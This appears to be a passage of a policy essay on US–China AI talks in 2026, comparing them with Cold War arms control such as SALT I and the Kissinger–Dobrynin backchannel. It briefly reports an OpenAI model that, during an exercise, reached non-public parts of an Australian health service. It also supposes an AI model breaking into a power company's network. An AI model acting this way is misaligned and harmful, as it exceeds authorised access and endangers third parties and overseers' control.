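Suppose a small agreement raises the second figure to 50%, by training staff and settling definitions, but lowers the first because the public worries less. If the first figure falls to 30%, the overall chance is 15% and the small agreement has helped. If it falls to 20%, the overall chance is 10% and the small agreement has hurt. These figures are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones, but the example shows why supporters and critics of a small agreement can both describe its effects correctly and still disagree about whether to make it.

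### What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI

The first American–Chinese understanding about AI concerned nuclear weapons. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The pledge was not binding, and neither government offered a way to verify it. The official dialogue that had opened in Geneva that May ended when the American administration changed. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes the dialogue's end mainly to how it was staffed.

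Talks resumed under Trump. He and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to start intergovernmental talks, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). In September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion, as McGuire had recommended.

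The two governments then published separate accounts of what they had agreed. The September wording below comes from ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both:

| Subject | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, September 2026 | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
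| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Military decisions, November 2026 | Bessent: "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Nothing in the official account |
| General safety, November 2026 | Trump: "at least minimum guardrails" | Xi: AI must always remain under human control |

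Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (SI), Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The Chinese government kept writing "AI". The disagreement is trivial, but it could cause trouble later if one side takes the dialogue to cover all AI and the other takes it to cover only the most advanced systems.

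At the same summit, the two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). This work may matter as much as the AI channel, since the two militaries would be the first to deal with an accident involving an armed drone.

The November entries are much weaker than the September ones because they rest on what American officials told television interviewers after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent gave more than one version of the military agreement. AsiaOne also quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which is a different rule from the one in the table. If a general approved an offensive and AI then chose each target without asking anyone, that would comply with this version but break the one in the table.

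*习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), China's official account of the meeting from the state news agency Xinhua, contains neither version. Xi calls for closer communication to guard against AI's risks and for AI to stay under human control, much as he had in September. Beijing may well accept the military rule, but it has not said so in its official account, where it normally would. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the rule would work.

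Trump openly acknowledged that the "minimum guardrails" amounted to little. He told NBC that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation meant to control or suppress the technology.

### The November dialogue and the undefined alert

The dialogue that both governments had promised for November may not have taken place. China's commerce ministry had described a September conversation as the first, which is presumably why both texts refer to a "next" exchange. On October 8 a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the new dialogue would begin and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred him to the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*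 (2026) still described the dialogue as due that month. By December 5 neither government appeared to have announced that it had taken place. Officials could count the conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, though a few minutes between presidents would not have settled any technical questions.

The incident channel is also unfinished. On November 10 Bessent still described it as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff it, which incidents would count, or what either side should do after an alert.

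Chinese officials seem to have wanted to settle these same points. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, draws on a person involved in the negotiations. It lists the questions for November: what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report, how soon to report them, what information to share, and what should happen to a side that fails to report. The last item would go further than the American statements, because a penalty would make using the channel obligatory.

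The threshold for warning the other side is harder to set than it was in 1971, because AI incidents are more common and much less clear than a possible nuclear explosion. In June 2026, during an internal exercise at OpenAI, one of the company's models got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI found no sign that the model had reached individual patients' records. It isn't obvious whether Washington should warn Beijing about an incident like this, which did not affect China but showed what an American model might do.

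A government may also prefer to keep quiet. Suppose an American AI model has broken into a Chinese power company's network. If the United States says nothing, there is a 10% chance that China will discover the intrusion and mistake it for an attack. The United States would then lose 100 points, so its expected loss from silence is 10. A warning would prevent the misunderstanding, but the United States would lose 15 points because the warning would reveal what the model can do and embarrass its developer. It therefore stays silent. If the two governments had agreed in advance not to use warnings as grounds for sanctions, the loss from a warning might fall to 5 points, and the United States would warn China. The rules for what happens after a warning could thus determine whether a government gives one.

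Governments also have to hear about an incident before they can report it. The superpowers owned their nuclear weapons and had officers watching them, but the first people to notice an AI incident will usually work for a company. A California law passed in 2025 gave developers 15 days to report most serious safety incidents to the state. That deadline is reasonable for informing a regulator but too slow for a government that needs to warn another over a hotline.

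Washington and Beijing have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998, but it has not led to any limit on either country's weapons. They added a military hotline in 2008. Ruhl credits the military line with calming Chinese fears of an American attack in 2020, but says that China has a history of ignoring such lines, as it did when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023. Chinese officials have long suspected that rules for safe encounters give American forces a licence to operate near their coast. They may be more interested in an AI channel, since they would have as much to gain as the Americans from a warning about a runaway model.

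### Lonergan's assessment and McGuire's objection

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, published about two weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, treats the September agreements as confidence-building measures, meant to reduce the chance that an accident leads to war. She argues that they should not be judged as arms control, because they would not slow AI development in either country or change the balance between them, and they include no means of enforcement or verification.

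Lonergan thinks the agreements could meet this more modest standard. The American and Chinese governments both want to win the AI contest, but both also worry about how AI might affect decisions on nuclear weapons. China said as early as 2021 that military AI could worsen strategic miscalculation and upset the global balance. Lonergan is cautious about the Cold War comparison because the rivalry and the technology are both different. She adds that Beijing fears AI could threaten the Communist Party's rule as well as international security. American and Chinese officials who report incidents to each other may therefore disagree about what counts as dangerous.

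Others are more hopeful that a small agreement could lead to larger ones. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student's runner-up entry in an essay contest, treats the Lima pledge as a starting point. It proposes that the two governments next set up a channel for incidents involving AI in military command systems, then agree on how to measure dangerous capabilities, and then test new models against three red lines, which would bar AI from improving itself without human approval, helping design weapons of mass destruction, or carrying out cyberattacks on its own. The essay argues for doing this soon, while only about two dozen organisations in the two countries work at the frontier. The incident channel would require little of either government, but the rule on self-improvement would restrict work that companies in both countries badly want to do.

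McGuire doubts that small agreements on AI will lead to larger ones. He thinks the nuclear pledge is no template, because he does not expect both sides to forgo the advantages of AI in any other military field. The pledge was easy in one respect, since neither government is known to have wanted a machine to decide on nuclear war. The early bans on bombs in orbit and on the seabed were easy in a similar way. Requiring a person to be involved in every decision by a missile defence system or a drone swarm would be harder to agree on, because it could make those systems slower than the enemy's.

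In the two years since the Lima pledge, the only extension of it has been a sentence that one side described on television. Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting would be evidence against McGuire's objection if Beijing confirmed it and the two sides agreed on the stricter wording. But the Chinese record does not mention it and "involved" has not been defined, so the objection still stands.

### First step or substitute

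A first step leaves something that a later limit could use. Even without a cap, Daley's agreement to declare large training runs would require the two governments to define a training run, and they would gradually build a record of who was conducting them. If they later wanted a cap, they would mainly need to agree on a number. A hotline for emergencies leaves much less for a later limit to use, unless officials also keep a shared record of the incidents and their causes.

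A limited agreement can also shift competition into the activities it still permits. After the test ban prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, money and scientists moved to underground testing, as Kennedy had promised the Joint Chiefs they would. If the United States and China agreed to keep humans in charge of major military operations and then both spent heavily on AI that picks targets within those operations, the agreement would have redirected their competition more than it restrained it.

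Staffing may be the easiest way for outsiders to judge whether a channel will last. The naval officers who ran the Incidents at Sea Agreement kept meeting under presidents of both parties, whereas the Geneva dialogue on AI did not continue past its first election. If career officials with technical staff run the new channel and hold regular drills, it has a fair chance of lasting beyond January 2029, when Trump's term ends.

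The governments could also commit themselves to a next step. Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not force the superpowers to disarm, but it put their promise in writing and gave more than a hundred other countries a chance to ask about it every five years. The September texts do not mention limits as a later subject, and no third country has a right to ask about them. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could agree there on one sentence that sets a date for discussing whether large training runs need a ceiling.

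## What summits and secret channels achieved

Trump and Xi would probably have to agree on that sentence themselves, because no official below them can promise a limit. People usually cite the agreements of 1972 as evidence that leaders can do this. Richard Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, broke a deadlock in the missile talks by negotiating secretly with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. The two governments then needed another year to turn the result into text, partly because the people who understood the details had not known about the secret talks. The State Department has since published many of the documents, and Gerard Smith, who led the official American delegation, gave his side in a memoir, *Doubletalk* (1980).

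### The deadlock over defences

In December 1970 the Soviet Union formally proposed a treaty on missile defences alone, leaving offensive missiles for later. It was still adding land-based missiles and did not want to stop. Nixon and Kissinger refused to separate the two subjects. Garrity and Mahan explain that the two men saw Safeguard, the planned American missile defence system, as their main leverage. A treaty on defences alone would have given up that leverage without slowing the Soviet build-up. Some American officials would have accepted a treaty on defences first anyway, because they thought neither side would need so many missiles once defences were capped.

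On January 9, 1971, Kissinger took an offer to the Soviet embassy. The United States would sign an ABM agreement if the Soviet Union started no new land-based missiles until the two sides had a formal agreement on offensive weapons. Dobrynin asked about submarines. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kissinger replied that he had no specific proposal and was mentioning them only so that Dobrynin would not feel misled if Washington raised them later. The leaders would settle the principle in an exchange of letters, and the official delegations would write the text.

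Nixon kept these talks secret from Smith and the secretaries of state and defence. He distrusted their departments, which he blamed for leaks, and he wanted the credit for any agreement. The Soviet side was less secretive towards its own government. That May, Dobrynin told Kissinger that his whole government was working on each sentence for the first time in nine years.

### Two sets of negotiators

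Dobrynin brought agreement in principle in February, and Kissinger expected to finish quickly. He drafted a letter that would have stopped new silo construction on April 1 and named only land-based launchers in the freeze. Another State Department *Memorandum of Conversation* describes the meeting where he presented it. In 70 minutes he and Dobrynin also discussed Berlin, the Middle East, Vietnam and a Soviet submarine tender in Cuba.

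The Soviet leaders then turned to their party congress, and Kissinger waited until late April for an answer. Moscow accepted the freeze in principle but wanted to discuss its details after an ABM agreement, according to a note published by the U.S. State Department.

In early May the head of the Soviet delegation in Vienna, Vladimir Semenov, described to Smith something very like Kissinger's offer. Smith had never heard of it, so he reported it to Washington as a new Soviet proposal. Kissinger would now have to answer his own offer through official channels. He telephoned Dobrynin on May 11 to complain that he could not explain the problem to his colleagues "because no one knows I have talked with you". In the State Department's published transcript, Dobrynin blames Semenov's habit of talking for hours and adds, "We know who is boss in the WH." Arms Control Wonk (2012) offers a less innocent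 explanation, that Soviet negotiators knew about the secret channel and sometimes used that knowledge to seek better terms.

Kissinger also wanted a written promise that the two sides would conclude both agreements at the same time. Dobrynin warned that changing the letter again would take two weeks, so Kissinger settled for Dobrynin's assurance. On May 20 Nixon announced on television that the two governments would "concentrate this year on working out" an ABM agreement and, together with it, agree on "certain measures" to limit offensive weapons.

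### What the announcement left unclear

Smith learned of the deal over breakfast the day before. His *Memorandum of Conversation* records that he told Kissinger he thought the product was good, but that the drafting was imprecise and critics would notice that the two countries had only agreed to agree. He also said he could take no responsibility for the wording. In his memoir, he recalled also pointing out that the freeze did not seem to cover submarine missiles.

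When the official talks resumed in July, the delegations disagreed about what their governments had announced. The Americans wanted to negotiate on defences and missiles in parallel, while the Soviets wanted to take them one after the other. They also disagreed about when the freeze would start and whether it included submarines. Late in 1971 Dobrynin told Kissinger that their earlier conversations had mostly been about land-based missiles. According to a third State Department *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kissinger agreed but maintained that the letters left him free to raise submarines. By February 1972 raising them had become harder, because Washington was planning a new submarine programme. Dobrynin said his military would see a freeze as a way to stop the Soviet programme while the Americans prepared theirs.

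SALT I took 30 months: about 14 of official talks before Kissinger's offer, four in the secret channel, and 12 to turn the result into two agreements.

It is hard to tell whether the official delegations could have reached the same bargain. Semenov's hints suggest that they could, but he may have been repeating what his superiors had already heard from Dobrynin. Smith thought the breakthrough was smaller than the White House claimed, because the Soviets had linked offence and defence from the beginning and had only partly abandoned the link in late 1970. Kissinger, in *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, credits the channel with the approach to arms limits, the Moscow summit and the 1971 agreement on access to Berlin. His best argument is that someone had to be able to trade across all these subjects, which no delegation in Vienna could do. That justifies a direct line to Dobrynin, but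 it doesn't explain why Smith could not have been told in confidence and asked to check the drafts.

### Counting submarines in Moscow

Kissinger travelled secretly to Moscow in April 1972. When Nixon arrived on May 22, the two sides had still not settled the limits on submarine missiles. At the summit, they agreed that the Soviet Union could have up to 950 modern submarine missiles on 62 boats. Above a starting level of 740, each new launcher would have to replace an old one, but they had not agreed on which existing launchers the 740 included.

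The Soviet Union had about 30 missiles on older nuclear submarines, which the Americans called the H class, and about 60 on old diesel boats, the G class. The more of these the starting level included, the fewer modern launchers the Soviet Union was credited with, and the more old ones it had to give up on the way to 950:

| What the 740 includes | Modern launchers at the start | Old launchers to retire before reaching 950 modern ones |
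|---|---|---|
| Modern submarines only | 740 | 210 |
| Modern and H class | 710 | 240 |
| Modern, H class and G class | 650 | 300 |

Kissinger wanted the last version, and on May 25 he argued for it in a meeting with the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, and Leonid Smirnov, who oversaw the Soviet arms industry. Kissinger had three White House aides with him but nobody from Smith's delegation. Just before they had to leave, he asked whether the 740 covered all nuclear submarines. Smirnov said it did and that this had always been the Soviet position, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversations*. Kissinger later wrote that neither he nor the negotiators in Helsinki had realized this.

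The diesel boats were still unresolved. Kissinger asked Smith for advice by telephone, and Smith answered in a *Backchannel Message From the Head of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Delegation* (1972) that he did not feel "sufficiently clued in to Moscow exchanges" to give a firm opinion. He first suggested leaving the boats out on certain conditions, then changed his mind and called the exclusion a "free ride" for the Soviets. Kissinger replied sharply that the missiles had a range of 300 to 700 miles, that the boats had to surface to fire them, and that they made up less than 3% of the Soviet force.

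He was probably right that they hardly mattered. After the ballet he proposed not counting them unless the Soviet Union put modern missiles on them. The meeting ended at 12:32 a.m., and both sides expected no signing before Sunday. But the Soviets accepted on Friday, and Nixon and Brezhnev signed that night.

Even then, the two sides had not settled the details. Kissinger had told Gromyko that the Soviets could convert the diesel boats into modern submarines under the agreement. In June, American officials decided to send Moscow a statement that it could not count those boats as replaceable by modern ones, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Verification Panel Meeting*. They also had to work out when the Soviets must start dismantling old launchers.

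### The price at home

Nixon needed support from officials he had bypassed. Arms Control Wonk's *Gerard C. Smith* describes how Nixon and Kissinger agreed to every new strategic weapons programme that the Pentagon wanted, while purging Smith's agency. Kennedy had also made promises to the military to secure the test ban, so secrecy only partly explains Nixon's concessions. But his deals were hurried, made without Smith's team, and left issues unresolved, which made them easy for hawks to attack.

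Senator Henry Jackson, whose amendment demanded equal numbers in the next treaty, also took advantage of the way the talks had been run. William Van Cleave drew on the SALT experience to describe to a US Senate subcommittee the weaknesses in how Americans negotiated with Moscow. Phyllis Schlafly, a conservative activist, complained that Americans got their first good look at the agreement when television cameras showed the champagne for the signing. Jackson also secured the appointment of General Edward Rowny to represent the Joint Chiefs in the next round, and Rowny opposed the treaty that came out of it. In 1974, in a dispute that grew out of the same diesel boats, Jackson accused Kissinger of secretly allowing the Soviets 70 extra submarine missiles, which Kissinger denied.

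The Senate still approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to two. The damage came later, when supporters of arms control had to defend SALT II against people who no longer believed what the White House said about such deals.

### Secret channels in other hands

Kissinger and Dobrynin were unusually well placed, since each could speak for his leader. An earlier channel worked badly. From 1961 Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, met a Soviet intelligence officer, Georgi Bolshakov, dozens of times. Their discussions of a test ban before the Vienna summit did not produce one. In the autumn of 1962 Bolshakov passed on Khrushchev's false assurance that the weapons going to Cuba were defensive, which Bolshakov may well have believed.

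A few weeks later Robert Kennedy used Dobrynin instead, and the channel helped end the missile crisis. On October 27 he told Dobrynin that the United States would remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey within four or five months, provided that Moscow kept this secret. The president could not have offered this openly without alarming his NATO allies. The secrecy also misled many Americans, who for years thought that Khrushchev had backed down in return for only a promise not to invade Cuba. That made it easier to believe that pressure alone produces agreement.

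### Why some summits moved the talks

Leaders can also trade in person, with mixed results:

| Summit | Options prepared beforehand | Whether both leaders could trade | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, 1960 | Some, on a test ban | No, after the spy-plane dispute | Collapsed at the opening |
| Vienna, 1961 | Few | Khrushchev would not | No progress on a test ban |
| Glassboro, 1967 | Hardly any | Not on defences alone | No date for talks |
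| Moscow, 1972 | Yes | Yes | SALT I signed |
| Vladivostok, 1974 | Yes | Yes | Framework for SALT II |
| Helsinki, 1975 | Yes | Barely | No progress on SALT II |
| Reykjavik, 1986 | Yes, on the Soviet side | Not on missile defence | No deal, but numbers for START I |

The Paris summit failed two weeks after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane. ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue* cites political scientist Joslyn Barnhart's argument that Khrushchev would have continued to seek better relations if Eisenhower had not flaunted American spying. John F. Kennedy, then running for president, instead blamed a "lack of long-range preparation". His criticism was partly unfair, because negotiators in Geneva had narrowed their differences on a test ban and hoped the leaders would settle the number of inspections. A year later, Kennedy himself went to Vienna without a bargain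 ready. Khrushchev would accept no more than three inspections, wanted a veto over the inspectors, and renewed his threats over Berlin.

At Glassboro, Kosygin rejected the American case for giving up missile defences. According to ChinaTalk, he angrily told McNamara that defence was moral and aggression immoral. He was willing to consider wider talks but left without setting a date for them.

The leaders had much more to work with at Vladivostok, because Kissinger had narrowed the differences in Moscow the month before and Brezhnev wanted a good start with a new American president. The State Department's *Study on US Soviet Summits, 1972-79* (1985) credits both factors. The *Vladivostok Agreement* (1974) records that the leaders agreed on equal totals and told their delegations to resume talks in Geneva in January and write the treaty. They did not settle how to treat the Soviet Backfire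 bomber and American cruise missiles, and that question later held up SALT II.

Reykjavik is the best example of what experts can do at a summit. Gorbachev arrived with a full set of proposals. On the first night, a group led by Paul Nitze and Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, worked until morning and agreed on how to count bombers and on the ceilings that START I later adopted. Akhromeyev knew enough to judge an offer and had the rank to accept it. Reagan and Gorbachev still failed to reach a deal the next day because they disagreed over missile defence. The summit also showed the danger of improvising. Reagan discussed eliminating all ballistic missiles without having asked the Joint Chiefs how that would affect American defences, and his allies were appalled.

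Summits seem to advance talks when officials have prepared options that both sides understand, the leaders can make concessions, and experts are available to draft the text of the deal. At the 1972 Moscow summit, the experts were in Helsinki and mostly uninformed, and a dispute over diesel submarines followed.

This pattern does not prove that better preparation would have prevented the failures. Governments prepare carefully when they already want an agreement, so their willingness may explain both the preparation and the success. Ford and Brezhnev prepared for Helsinki and had succeeded at Vladivostok eight months earlier, but they made no progress on SALT. By then détente was losing support in the United States, and Ford had less room for concessions. The State Department study concludes that the summits of the 1970s resolved only a "limited number" of deadlocks and supplemented the regular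 talks without replacing them.

Leaders also care about status, which can help. The Soviets highly valued the statement of Basic Principles signed in Moscow in 1972 because they read it as American recognition that they were an equal superpower. Nixon envied the credit Kennedy had won for the test ban. Sam Altman appealed to a similar motive in September 2026 when he said that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for an AI deal. But a leader who badly wants a summit may make concessions to get one. When Nixon wanted a dramatic peace move in 1970, after the invasion of Cambodia, Dobrynin stalled and raised other issues that Kissinger regarded as Soviet conditions for a meeting.

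### The sequence of Trump–Xi meetings

The official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024 had almost none of these advantages. Biden and Xi had agreed to hold the talks but had not given their delegations a bargain to work out, and the two teams had different expertise.

Trump and Xi's meeting in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, 2025, was much better prepared, but the preparation was mainly about trade. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, had led talks in Geneva, London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur over the previous six months. AI was a minor subject in Busan, where Trump and Xi agreed on a truce covering tariffs and Chinese controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics.

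They have since met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington on September 24 and in Shenzhen on November 19, and they are due to meet in Miami in mid-December. AI has become more prominent at these meetings, which have produced an incident channel, a dialogue and a loosely reported understanding on military AI. The time between meetings has shrunk from about four months to two to one. Frequent meetings keep officials busy and give them deadlines, but a month is very little time to work out what counts as a training run or how to check one. Smith's delegation needed a year to turn the May 1971 announcement into text.

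Before the Washington meeting, neither leader wanted a slowdown. Trump wrote that the only guardrail America needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the American debate "fear-mongering", according to Fortune's *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, expected little agreement. The Atlantic Council was slightly more hopeful, advising readers not to rely on the two leaders to slow AI down, but not to rule it out either. Its companion piece, *Trump and Xi should rethink how to run the AI race* (2026), argued that frontier AI had to be at the top of their agenda. The meeting justified the caution, since it produced communication but no limits. But the two leaders had dismissed guardrails in mid-September and agreed on an alert system within two weeks,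 so their public statements are not a perfect guide to what they will sign.

### Bessent, He and the chip controls

The channel between Scott Bessent and He Lifeng is useful in the same way Kissinger's was, because each man has his leader's confidence and can discuss several subjects at once. Both governments publicly announce the meetings, so other officials at least know the channel exists. Its weakness for AI is that both men come from economic policy, whereas Kissinger, though not a missile engineer, had spent years writing about nuclear strategy.

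Other institutions hold the technical knowledge. In the United States, CAISI tests models, the Energy Department's laboratories understand nuclear and other weapons risks, and the companies know most about their own systems. In China, the Cyberspace Administration regulates public models, other ministries oversee industry and science, and universities and state-backed laboratories do much of the safety research. Several of these Chinese institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association in 2025 to represent the country in talks abroad.

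Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). People from CAISI and its Chinese counterparts would need to take part. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the chip controls. Chinese officials may find it awkward to discuss their models' weaknesses with a department that could use the information against them.

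The two governments tried to keep chip controls out of the September AI talks, but the subject keeps coming up because the same leaders and officials handle both. The American rule on renting chips abroad took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. AsiaOne reports that Bessent has voiced differences with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions, though he later played them down. A Chinese negotiator might reasonably wonder whether Bessent could deliver a concession on chips. Bessent also said that Chinese firms were placing few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip they can buy under licence. If so, an offer of more H200s would be worth little, and Washington would have to offer better chips to get a serious limit in return.

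Kissinger deliberately linked negotiations on different subjects. In May 1971 he told the American ambassador to drag out the Berlin talks to pressure Moscow over missiles. Linkage gives negotiators more to trade, but it also means a dispute over one subject can delay progress on another. In Miami, Trump and Xi are expected to deal with the future of the tariff truce and with tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. An agreement on AI could become more likely if one of them wants a larger package, but AI could also get little time at the end of the meeting.

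### Talks between experts

Unofficial "Track 2" talks have explored technical questions in more depth than official ones. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua CISS began a dialogue on AI and international security in 2019, and its participants have worked on shared definitions of AI terms. The participants also discussed human control of nuclear weapons before Biden and Xi affirmed it in 2024, although this doesn't show that they caused the pledge. In 2023, people from OpenAI and Anthropic met privately with Chinese experts in Geneva.

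Another series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brings together senior scientists such as Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Neither government has turned these into a limit, and the scientists cannot make concessions on a government's behalf.

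This record is respectable for unofficial talks. The Pugwash scientists discussed missile defence for about eight years before the ABM Treaty, and their influence on it is still disputed. Time's review, *DOUBLETALK by Gerard Smith*, reports Smith's view that official negotiations also serve as a safety valve, even when they are stalled. The Soviet government eventually put a Pugwash participant, Alexander Shchukin, on its delegation to the official talks. If Chinese and American participants in the AI dialogues join the official talks too, their definitions will have a much better chance of ending up in an agreement.

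### Signs that the leaders are producing limits

The May 1971 announcement was badly drafted, but it named the weapons to be limited, aimed for an agreement that year, and gave the work to existing delegations. Trump and Xi's statements on AI have done none of this for frontier models. If the Miami statement specifies something to restrict, such as the size of training runs, and assigns named technical officials to write the terms, it will be closer to the 1971 announcement than anything the two governments have said so far. The governments would also need to publish the same text, since in September they could not agree even on whether to call the subject AI.

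Matching domestic orders from Washington and Beijing would be stronger evidence. Each government could tell its companies to report planned training runs above a certain size, or to delay the largest ones. Companies would complain if the orders burdened them, and outsiders would notice.

The lack of such signs today is weaker evidence than it looks. In April 1971, newspaper readers would have concluded that the missile talks were stuck, though Dobrynin was about to bring Kissinger the answer he wanted. Trump and Xi may have an unreported private channel on AI. But Nixon eventually had to tell Smith about the secret talks, because someone had to write the treaty. A secret agreement on AI would likewise have to become public before companies could obey it.
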